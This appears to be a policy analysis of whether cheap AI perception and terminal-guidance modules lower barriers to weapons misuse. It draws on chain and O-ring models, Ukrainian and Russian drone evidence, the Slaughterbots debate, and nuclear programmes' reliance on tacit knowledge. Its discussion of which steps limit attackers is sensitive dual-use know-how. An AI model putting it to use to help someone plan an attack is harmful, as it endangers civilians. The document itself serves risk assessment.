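# Which barriers to weapons misuse remain once AI perception and targeting can be bought off the shelf

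## The question, its terms and a simple model of a chain of steps

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets images, sound, radar and other sensor data. A generation ago, researchers were still trying to write a program that could reliably pick out a car in a photograph. Doorbells, phones and hobby drones now have that ability built in, and the parts that provide it are cheap. Armed forces also use such parts in weapons, where software tracks a moving object and steers the weapon towards it.

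For much of the twentieth century, guidance was one of the hard parts of a precise weapon, and few organisations outside the richer states could build it. This gave some protection against misuse, meaning the deliberate and unlawful use of a technology to harm people. If the ability to recognise and home in on a target can now be bought cheaply, what still limits misuse? Very little may remain if guidance was the main obstacle. But if a weapon depends on many other things going right, cheap perception may change the outcome only slightly. The answer depends largely on whether those other things stay as hard as they were, since the progress in AI that made perception cheap may also be making some of them easier.

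Evidence on this question comes from weapons programmes, recent wars and trials in which people attempt tasks with and without AI. Interpreting it requires defined terms and a way to reason about a project with many steps.

### Terms

A perception module is the hardware and software that detects, classifies or tracks objects in sensor data. A doorbell camera that can tell a visitor from a cat contains one. Targeting means selecting an object to strike and guiding a vehicle to it. A camera drone that films a cyclist works similarly. Its software finds the people in view, the owner taps on one of them, and the drone follows. The machine perceives and steers while a person selects, so designers can automate perception and targeting separately, and can automate only part of targeting. Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight, towards an object that someone has already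 selected. Parking assistance in a car works the same way. The driver chooses the space and drives up to it, and the car steers itself over the final metres.

A commodity component is a ready-made part that many buyers can get cheaply and without specialist knowledge. An AA battery is an example, because its buyers don't need to know any electrochemistry. A product made of commodity components isn't necessarily a commodity itself, just as a restaurant can still fail even though anyone can buy a good oven.

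A restaurant needs knowledge, among other things, and some kinds of knowledge are easier to pass on than others. In *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on how states train their nuclear scientists, Carrigan (2007) distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge, using definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and send in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough is tacit. People acquire tacit knowledge by practising or by learning from someone who already has it, which Carrigan says works best in person. The words in brackets matter for AI because a system trained on enough records of people's work might be able to supply tacit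 knowledge that nobody has written down yet, but some tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down.

Systems integration means getting parts that each work on their own to work together reliably. A familiar example is a laptop, a router and a printer that each pass their own tests but still won't print a page. The fault is in how the devices interact, which their separate manuals don't cover.

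A bottleneck is a step whose difficulty limits the whole effort even when other steps become easy. For example, widening a motorway does little for drivers who must all cross a one-lane bridge at the end.

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with an AI system than they would without it. If a pupil scores 70 after working with a tutor and would have scored 60 with the textbook alone, the uplift is ten marks, however much the tutor knows. Researchers call the comparison condition the baseline, and in studies of AI it is usually internet access without AI. Uplift can be large on one exam question but small on the exam as a whole, and claims about AI and weapons often confuse uplift on one step with uplift on the whole task.

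### Types of actor

Who is making the attempt matters as much as what they are attempting. A lone novice has no relevant training and no help. A trained individual has a degree or practical experience, though usually in only one field. An organised group has some money and several people who can divide the work. A state has laboratories, a workforce, years to work and authority over its own territory.

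A barrier for one of these actors may not be a barrier for another. A page of engineering mathematics stops many novices but no engineers. Needing a large workshop can stop an individual but is a minor problem for a government. Larger groups also face barriers that someone acting alone does not, such as keeping fifty people working together in secret.

A statement such as "AI gives considerable uplift" is therefore incomplete until it names who receives the uplift. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, includes this in its model by sorting individuals by scientific training. The categories differ greatly in size, and their members differ in what they could already do without AI. The report is about attacks by individuals and very small groups. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction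 Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, think the wider field pays too much attention to such attacks. They complain that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", in a passage quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Their complaint is also relevant to perception and targeting, because evidence that a novice still fails with a cheap module does not show whether an organisation that already has engineers would fail.

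### The chain

Some work is worth little unless all of it goes right. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. For a project of this kind the arithmetic is short. Call the chance that the first step succeeds p₁. Call the chance that the second succeeds, given that the first has, p₂, and so on up to the last step, n. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then

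P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a project has four steps, one of which is perception. The calculation does not depend on what the other three are. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Perception | Step B | Step C | Step D | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| AI makes perception certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| The same AI also raises each other step by half | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | about 10% |

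Perfect perception doubles the overall chance of success, but 97 attempts in 100 still fail. Doubling is the most that perception can contribute, because making a step certain multiplies the overall chance by one divided by that step's old chance, here 1 ÷ 0.5. Further improvements to the module then make no difference. In the last row, raising the chance of success at each of the three remaining steps by half multiplies the overall chance by about 3.4. Modest improvements at several steps can therefore matter more than a complete solution at one, and a study of perception alone would miss most of the change.

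The same calculation shows why the type of actor matters. The project in the table could belong to an organised group. A novice might have a 5% chance of managing perception and a 0.1% chance of managing everything else. Making perception certain raises the novice's chance of success twentyfold, from one in 20,000 to one in 1,000. For a state with a 95% chance of managing perception and a 60% chance of managing the rest, it raises the chance of success from 57% to 60%, a gain of about a twentieth. The novice gains far more as a ratio, but the state gains about thirty times as much in percentage points. Both measures are correct, but a report of uplift that gives only one can mislead.

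The effort a project takes matters as well as its chance of success, because an actor may give up, run out of money or attract attention before finishing. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks of work, 20 of them on perception. If perception no longer takes any work, 80 weeks remain, so the project goes at most 1.25 times as fast (100 ÷ 80). This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. The actual gain may be smaller. If one person was building the perception system while colleagues did work that took longer, removing that job saves labour but does not bring the finishing date forward.

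Yet labour saved at one step can go into another. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, analyse a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time doing the others better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating others, and estimates that treat each task separately are wrong. In the example above, the 20 weeks that perception no longer needs could raise the chances of success at steps B, C and D even if the AI offered no help with them. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of interdependent steps, some of which AI can carry out. The gains from automation depend on how those steps cluster in the sequence as well as on how many there are, so a count of them is a poor guide to how far AI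 changes the whole. Consistent with this, their data on existing work show that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer gave this kind of reasoning its best-known form. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. He describes a firm whose product requires n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

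E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Defining skill in this way covers more than outright failure. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who never ruins any and always leaves them slightly worse than they could be. For weapons, likewise, the result of a weak step may be a device that works badly or unpredictably.

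Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of a good one. Buying more perception modules therefore does not help a weapons project whose weakness lies elsewhere. Bottlenecks are severe in this model, because halving skill in just two tasks cuts output by 75%, however good everyone else is. The reward for skill in all the other tasks also falls by 75%, since excellent work is worth little in a product that will probably fail.

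Improving one task also makes improvements in every other task more valuable, which is a reason not to be complacent. In the invented example, raising step B from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of success when perception is at 0.5, and 1.5 points when perception is certain. Off-the-shelf perception therefore gives an actor more reason to work on the steps that are still difficult, and any later help with those steps raises the chance of success by more.

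Kremer built the model to explain wages and national incomes. He presents it as consistent with a list of facts, each of which could have other causes. The firms in his model sell in competitive markets and can hire whom they like. A clandestine group can do neither, so this report uses the model only as an analogy and does not claim that it has been fitted to any weapons programme.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

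A model of a single actor's chain does not show which actors are most likely to complete it. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) addresses that question for the misuse of biology. In its model, an actor must pass a series of independent steps, and the chance of passing each one follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for actors with little power, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the most powerful. Power follows a power law across actors, so there are very many weak actors and a few very strong ones.

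Weak actors far outnumber strong ones, but strong actors are more likely to succeed at each step, and this advantage compounds along the chain. If a harmful event did occur when the chain was long, a highly capable actor would probably be behind it. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

An example with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step, ten strong actors each have an 80% chance, and all of them try. With six steps, the weak actors produce 0.01 successes on average and the strong ones 2.6. With two steps and no change in anyone's skill, the averages are 100 and 6.4.

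When a step can be bought off the shelf, it is almost removed from the chain. In this model, the balance between types of actor depends on how many demanding steps remain once perception is removed, and on how much the steps differ in difficulty. Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ, the hardest one holds actors back the most. Buying perception off the shelf would then change little unless perception had been the hardest step. Montague (2023), in a reply to their paper, stresses its concession that one step much harder than all the others might overturn its conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat. Whether such a step exists is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for each kind of weapon.

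The model describes who would probably be responsible if an event took place, but not how likely any event is. Its scope is therefore narrower than its title might suggest.

### Where the chain misleads

The formula is exact as long as each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. In practice people tend to estimate each step on its own and multiply, which treats the steps as unrelated. The steps are often related, because a group that is good at step B may be good at step C for the same reasons, such as competent leaders, money and patience. Multiplying separate estimates therefore makes a capable group look weaker than it is. For example, if every group able to pass B could also pass C, the chance at C given success at B would be 1 instead of 0.3, and the project in the first row of the table would succeed 5% of the time instead of 1.5%.

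Real projects also allow repeated attempts. A step with a 20% chance of success has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries if the tries are independent. Often they are not, because someone who lacks a skill tends to fail in the same way each time. Each attempt also costs money and risks discovery. Substitution works in a similar way. An actor who cannot do something may be able to hire someone who can, or reach the same end by a different method, so what matters is the chance that any of these options works. Substitutes have drawbacks too. Kremer describes how McDonald's, unable to buy or import good enough beef in Russia, arranged to produce its own. Firms that do this avoid an unreliable supplier but take on a longer chain of steps, in which more can go wrong.

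The overall risk also depends on the number of actors. If ten independent groups each have a 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14%; at 3% each, it is 26%. AI could raise this overall chance by drawing in new actors or by letting existing ones try more often, and these call for different responses. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a study of cyberattacks, therefore splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor.

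Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) adds several of these complications back to the chain by allowing for more than one group, alternative routes and repeated attempts over the years. With its illustrative inputs, each serious attempt has a 5% to 6% chance of success, and the chance of an attack within a decade is 29%. A low chance of success per attempt can therefore still mean a high chance that some attempt succeeds. Halving the chance of success at two stages of the chain lowers the ten-year figure to 8%, because partial improvements in defence multiply together, as partial improvements in attack do.

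An actor may also drop the ambitious plan and choose something simpler. Kremer's firms do this when they decide how complicated a product to make. They add tasks until the proportional gain from a more elaborate product, B′(n)/B(n), no longer exceeds the proportional loss from one more opportunity for error, −log q. Where skill is low, the loss is large and firms stop at simpler products, which is consistent with rich countries making aircraft and poorer ones making textiles. People who intend harm face a comparable choice. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, they weigh costs against benefits and try to pick the tool most likely to achieve their goal. A barrier that blocks one weapon may therefore divert an attacker towards a cruder one. This still reduces harm if the cruder weapon does less damage, but a model that covers only the blocked weapon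 will count the diversion as a complete success.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to chain models of terrorism mainly because terrorists change their plans in response to defences. Engineers developed such models for machinery, which does not adapt in this way. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose, and the number of civilian deaths ended up about the same. Downes and Hobbs also object to the fixed order of the steps, since what is known of illicit groups does not suggest that they proceed linearly. Finally, they find the procedure circular, because an analyst has to put in the probability that a group will choose a certain course, although the model should help to explain the group's choices.

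Their other objection is to the numbers themselves. Published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack run from one in three billion to more than one in two. Multiplying probabilities helps to produce such gaps. Ten steps at 90% each give an overall chance of 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%, yet nobody has evidence fine enough to tell 80% from 90% for an event that has never happened. Even the number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can be treated as one task with a q of 0.97 or three tasks with a q of about 0.99 each. The product is the same, but an analyst who splits one task into three and mistakenly keeps 0.97 for each will make the project look harder than it is. The National Academies found a similar weakness in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 ranking of biological threats, where the order depended on the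 assumptions behind each of the model's many steps. Righetti, who does put figures on his own model, notes that experts using similar models can reach vastly different conclusions.

The chain therefore organises the question and does not estimate any real risk. Bunn writes that nobody can reliably calculate the risk he models, and he offers the model as a way to make assumptions explicit. Downes and Hobbs would keep such models for the same purpose and to find exactly where experts disagree. According to a study summarised in a literature review by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university research laboratory, readers should look for "insights that are general and not very sensitive to particular parameter values". The 3% and 10% in the table do not qualify, because different inputs would change them, but the ceiling on what perfect perception can add does, as long as the other steps stay as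 hard as they were.

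## How far perception and targeting can now be bought

How close an actor can get to that ceiling depends on what the modules on sale can do. Most of the public evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, and this evidence supports much stronger conclusions about terminal guidance than about software that finds and chooses targets.

### What the modules do

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine sends live video to a pilot, who steers by it. Both armies jam radio signals, so the link often fails shortly before the drone arrives. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (October 2025) describes the usual remedy. While the video still works, the pilot selects an object on the screen. Onboard software then tracks that object and steers towards it, even after the link has failed. The article calls this "not exactly a technological revolution" and compares it to the focus tracking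 that good cameras have had for years.

This is terminal guidance, and its software can be fairly simple because it only has to recognise the same object from one moment to the next and keep the weapon pointed at it. Satellite navigation had already made it cheap to reach a fixed point on a map, and tracking adds the ability to follow a moving target.

### Suppliers, prices and spread

According to *Smart weapons*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in 2026, Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry also reports that the state's marketplace for defence technology offers military units 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition and terminal guidance.

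These figures count products and firms, and the number of drones that carry the software is less clear. The ministry wants all front-line drones to have it, which implies that some still do not. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Use has grown considerably since then. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for those that strike further behind the front.

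The modules are cheap. The Kyiv Independent reported that one Ukrainian company's modules cost roughly $70. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), published by an Australian policy institute, lists the cheapest version of a module from the same company at $150. The two prices may be for different products, so they are weak evidence of a trend. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, a trade-press article, states without a source that a module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone.

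The low price of a good module understates what it cost to create, because much of that cost fell on the state and on the units that recorded the footage. The ministry lets companies train their software on its battlefield data, including a collection of five million labelled images, and more than 100 firms have used another of its data platforms. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, told the Strategist that developers must constantly update such systems to keep up with conditions at the front, so a module that works well this year may work less well next year.

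General-purpose perception modules are clearly commodity components, and CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on freely available computer vision to keep costs down. Combat-tested modules are cheap and ready-made for armed forces that buy them, but the state marketplace serves military units, not the general public.

Russia has moved in the same direction. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* reported in July 2026 that a Russian drone costing about $10,000, originally a decoy, had received the same AI-assisted guidance as attack drones priced at $50,000 to $100,000. An operator still picks the target. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist cited by the Strategist, says Russia already uses drones with this kind of guidance extensively. Terminal guidance has therefore reached cheaper weapons in both arsenals, although in each case a state's arms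 industry put it there.

### How well the guidance works

The most widely repeated performance figures come from people who make or use the modules. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers, and reports that autonomous navigation, in which it includes the final approach, raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Success here means landing within a "reasonable radius", which is less demanding than hitting a chosen point on a vehicle. CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but this is close to the same claim, because a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

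The head of the company with the $70 module gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from a single brigade. If the other steps in the chain stay the same, that rise multiplies the overall chance of success by four. Perfect guidance would multiply it by five. If the claim held generally, there would be little left to gain at this step.

AI's advantage may not hold generally. In Euromaidan Press's (2025) summary of a *Forbes* article, one practitioner disputes that the 80% figure shows an advantage for AI, because a skilled human pilot with well-prepared equipment can match it. The benefit would then depend heavily on the pilot's skill. Other evidence from CSIS fits this reading, since soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand used to require many hours of practice. Interviewees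 in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* likewise stress how much skill it takes to fly a cheap drone without such aids. This skill is a form of tacit knowledge, and software now supplies much of it for the last part of the flight.

Another complication is that the enemy adapts. In September 2025, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. The makers could still be right, since drones with modules may be doing better than drones without them while defences lower the hit rates of both. Comparing this year's drones with last year's would mix the two effects. A sound figure would need to compare drones with and without modules in the same months and on the same stretch of front.

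Independent measurements are hard to find. The Strategist reports that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems earlier in the war and that some proved ineffective. It calls for trusted benchmarks, standard tests that let buyers compare products. The head of the company behind the 20-to-80 claim also says the industry needs them. The modules very probably help where jamming is heavy, since both armies keep adopting them, but the evidence for how much they help comes largely from interested parties.

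### From steering to choosing

Eighteen months ago there was good reason to doubt that even the terminal guidance worked reliably. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had shifted effort to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a decades-old idea that avoids jamming without AI.

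Later events have made that assessment outdated for terminal guidance. But the institute did not regard a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person had to tell it what to attack, because such a drone cannot distinguish targets by itself. Its scepticism about drones doing that harder task has held up better.

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews from early 2026, found that navigation, recognition and targeting assistance were increasingly common as separate functions. Its interviewees had not seen one weapon that combined them all reliably at scale. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard disagreed, saying both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected adoption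 to increase within 18 months. A few months earlier, the maker of the $70 module had told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that he saw no sign of "massive deployment".

The gap between a demonstration and mass use is wide partly because searching for targets is a different problem from tracking them. As an invented example, suppose a camera passes over 10 tanks and 1,000 other objects. Software that finds 70% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other objects for tanks will flag seven tanks and 20 other objects. If the software only has to track a tank that a person has already clicked on, the other objects hardly matter.

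Published figures for recognition rarely cover both missed targets and false alarms. The Ukrainian ministry states that its system detects 70% of the enemy equipment in drone video and takes 2.2 seconds per item, but it does not say how often the system flags the wrong thing. The founder of a German company told Euromaidan Press that his software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, that number was a score the software attached to each vehicle on the screen, and software can give a high score to a wrong identification. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said in the same article that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots had spotted. People are even harder to classify than vehicles. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had worked out how to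 tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

Errors of this kind give an army strong reasons to keep a person in charge, because it does not want to hit its own troops and has legal duties towards civilians. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine will not let its long-range drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so much time over Russian cities. An attacker who does not care who dies has no such reason to wait for better software, so military caution is weak evidence about what would restrain misuse.

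The ministry says that a human operator always makes the final decision to select and engage a target. Outsiders cannot easily check such statements. Both sides have given similar assurances about their command software, and Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, said it was "impossible to find out" how far these were true. She added that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests. The software may then largely determine the target even though a person formally selects it.

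In at least one attack, no person seems to have picked the final target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that AI had chosen the final target, the *New York Times* reported in August. The drone had no antenna and could direct itself to a type of object it had been programmed to spot, probably propane tanks at a petrol station, according to an Al Jazeera article republished as the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

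The investigators belong to one side of the war. The strike was probably not the first attempt, since the Institute for the Study of War had described Russian field tests a year earlier with drones that reportedly chose targets without an operator's approval. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report, the drone in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and the debris killed the three people. If the investigators are right, software can now choose a target in combat, but a single strike that apparently fell short of its target does not show that it can do so reliably.

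Expectations have moved quickly since the makers' cautious statements of 2025. In September 2026 Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds to thousands of them could plausibly be operating within the next few years (McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). A month later President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year (Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Tsvok had predicted in June that AI systems would soon merge into a single network overseeing the battlefield, leading to a "war of operating systems" within three to five years (Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026)). These forecasts concern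 different things, and two come from officials of a country at war that depends on foreign support. None of the three people described reliable target selection at scale as something an army can already buy.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

Well before this war, people were arguing about what cheap perception would lead to. In November 2017 campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which armed forces develop tiny drones that can each find and kill a person without human control. Terrorists soon obtain them, and mass killings follow around the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, defended the film's warning, arguing that cheap mass killing was already feasible because existing components only had to be combined and made smaller.

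Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the think tank CNAS, called the scenario "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He objected that the film also assumed that governments would mass-produce such weapons, that nobody would have an effective defence, that terrorists would get hold of the weapons, and that they could launch large coordinated attacks. After Russell and his colleagues responded, Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen. He added that such disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. His case did not depend on a $70 module failing, so proof that one works would not have settled the argument.

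Events since then bear most directly on mass production. Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry wants AI on every one at the front. Governments have shown that they will make small attack drones in enormous numbers and fit them with cheap perception, which partly supports the film's premise, but they have done so to stop vehicles, troops and supplies in a conventional war. Nothing comparable has happened with miniature drones for killing chosen individuals in a crowd. A person interviewed by the Australian Army Research Centre calls a scenario much like the film's "very far from that industrial reality", but also says that nothing from civilian AI works in combat. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian evidence, so the first deserves limited weight.

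Evidence from the war mostly supports Scharre's view of defences. Both armies have answered drones with jamming, physical obstacles, camouflage and gun teams, and the falling hit rate that Makarchuk described suggests that these measures work. But terminal guidance spread because it makes jamming less effective. Attackers and defenders seem to gain only temporary advantages over each other, a contest the film left out. Both armies also expect attack every day, so their experience reveals less about how well civilians in a country at peace would be protected.

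Leakage to terrorists is harder to judge from this war, because the main users on both sides are states. In the film, a finished military weapon escapes from government control, but civilians already own general-purpose perception, the component that made the film seem futuristic. Scharre's point about keeping military weapons out of the wrong hands still applies to the complete weapon but no longer to that component.

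The large coordinated attack in the film also goes beyond what the war in Ukraine has so far produced. CSIS found in early 2025 that swarms, in which drones communicate and adapt as a group, had not advanced past small-scale experiments. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that mass drone attacks in Ukraine usually depend on human planning and pre-programmed routes, although it also notes successful battlefield trials of swarms. Ukrainian units now launch hundreds of mid-range attack drones a day, many with AI targeting. These launches depend on planners, trained crews and a steady supply of replacements, which buying the module does not provide.

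## Nuclear weapons and the knowledge that documents do not carry

The gap between what anyone can obtain and a working weapon is wider for nuclear weapons than for drones. Much of the relevant physics has been public for decades, but few states have built a nuclear weapon. One explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge. Two Edinburgh sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, made the best-known case for this in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Carrigan uses their definition of tacit knowledge.

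They dispute the common belief that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb. They agree that only a social catastrophe would make the world lose explicit knowledge that exists in thousands of copies. Tacit knowledge is more fragile, because skills decay without practice and disappear when the last people who have them die, unless someone younger has learned them. Anyone who wants a lost skill back has no complete instructions to follow and must go through something like the original process of discovery. Archaeologists who taught themselves to make stone tools had to do this, and they cannot be sure that their technique matches the ancient one. So if making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge specific to that work, a world that stopped making them for perhaps two generations would have to reinvent them, even if it still had all the documents.

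Everything rests on that "if", and most of the article is evidence for it.

### Judgement in the laboratory

The founders of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected an easy task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, because putting a bomb together would be simple once others had produced the material for it. The first staffing plan, in autumn 1942, provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory had taken on some extra work, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the growth mainly to practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

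The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of US weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, which held decades of explicit knowledge, but they described the programs as approximations and said it took "judgment" to know which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and failed, because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to about 70.

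In the factories, too, written specifications never covered everything, so production workers learned how to fill the gaps. When a part had a slight scratch, the plant asked the designers whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that knowledge of this kind exists in exchanges between groups as well as in individuals. The requests about scratched parts are an example, since neither the plant nor the designers could have settled the matter alone. If Sims is right, hiring one expert gives a programme only part of the knowledge it needs, and a laboratory could lose knowledge without losing staff if two groups stopped working together.

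### Programmes that had to do the work again

The third body of evidence is the history of later programmes. If documents were enough, a state with a good description of a working bomb should have needed much less time and effort than the Americans did. Even states that set out to copy should have progressed slowly if tacit knowledge matters. The table gives the approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected.

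| Programme | Start | First test | Years taken | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A stolen description, but no experienced people |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Little contact with experienced designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design |
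| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it, and chose to copy that bomb because copying seemed safest. When the chief designer asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

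British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping that Britain would not have to repeat the work done there. In 1944 they expected that a research establishment of fewer than 400 people could cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including over 1,000 working on weapons, and the scientists had changed the design they had meant to copy.

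Pakistan may have had the most explicit help. According to US officials, China gave it the full design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan still took several years to master the design, and one official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Iraq is the nuclear case closest to off-the-shelf perception, because it tried to solve many of the difficulties by buying equipment. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with ample money, a fairly large technical workforce and plenty of computing power, and it bought much of its equipment from Western companies. When international inspectors examined the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no weapon, and experts disagreed about how close it had come. One leading American designer called its designs primitive, although each improved on the one before. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame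 a shortage of skilled people above all, but they also mention an Israeli air raid in 1981 and purchases that other governments intercepted. The case therefore can't separate the effect of missing skill from these other causes, but it does show that a well-funded state can own much of the right equipment for years without producing a weapon.

### What the interviews and histories cannot settle

Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so the interviewees had an interest in claiming that only experienced people could judge a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not call the programs sufficient. That is a fair reply, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons,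 and their experience may not apply to simpler ones.

The histories have a different weakness. Every foreign programme had to produce its own nuclear material while it worked on design, so the dates do not show how long design alone would have taken. Programmes also differed in urgency and resources. Britain had experienced people and took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. This does not show that experience was useless, because Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while the British one had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. For the same reason, a slow programme elsewhere is weak evidence that experience was essential. The paper deliberately does not use the dates to estimate how long a weapon takes.

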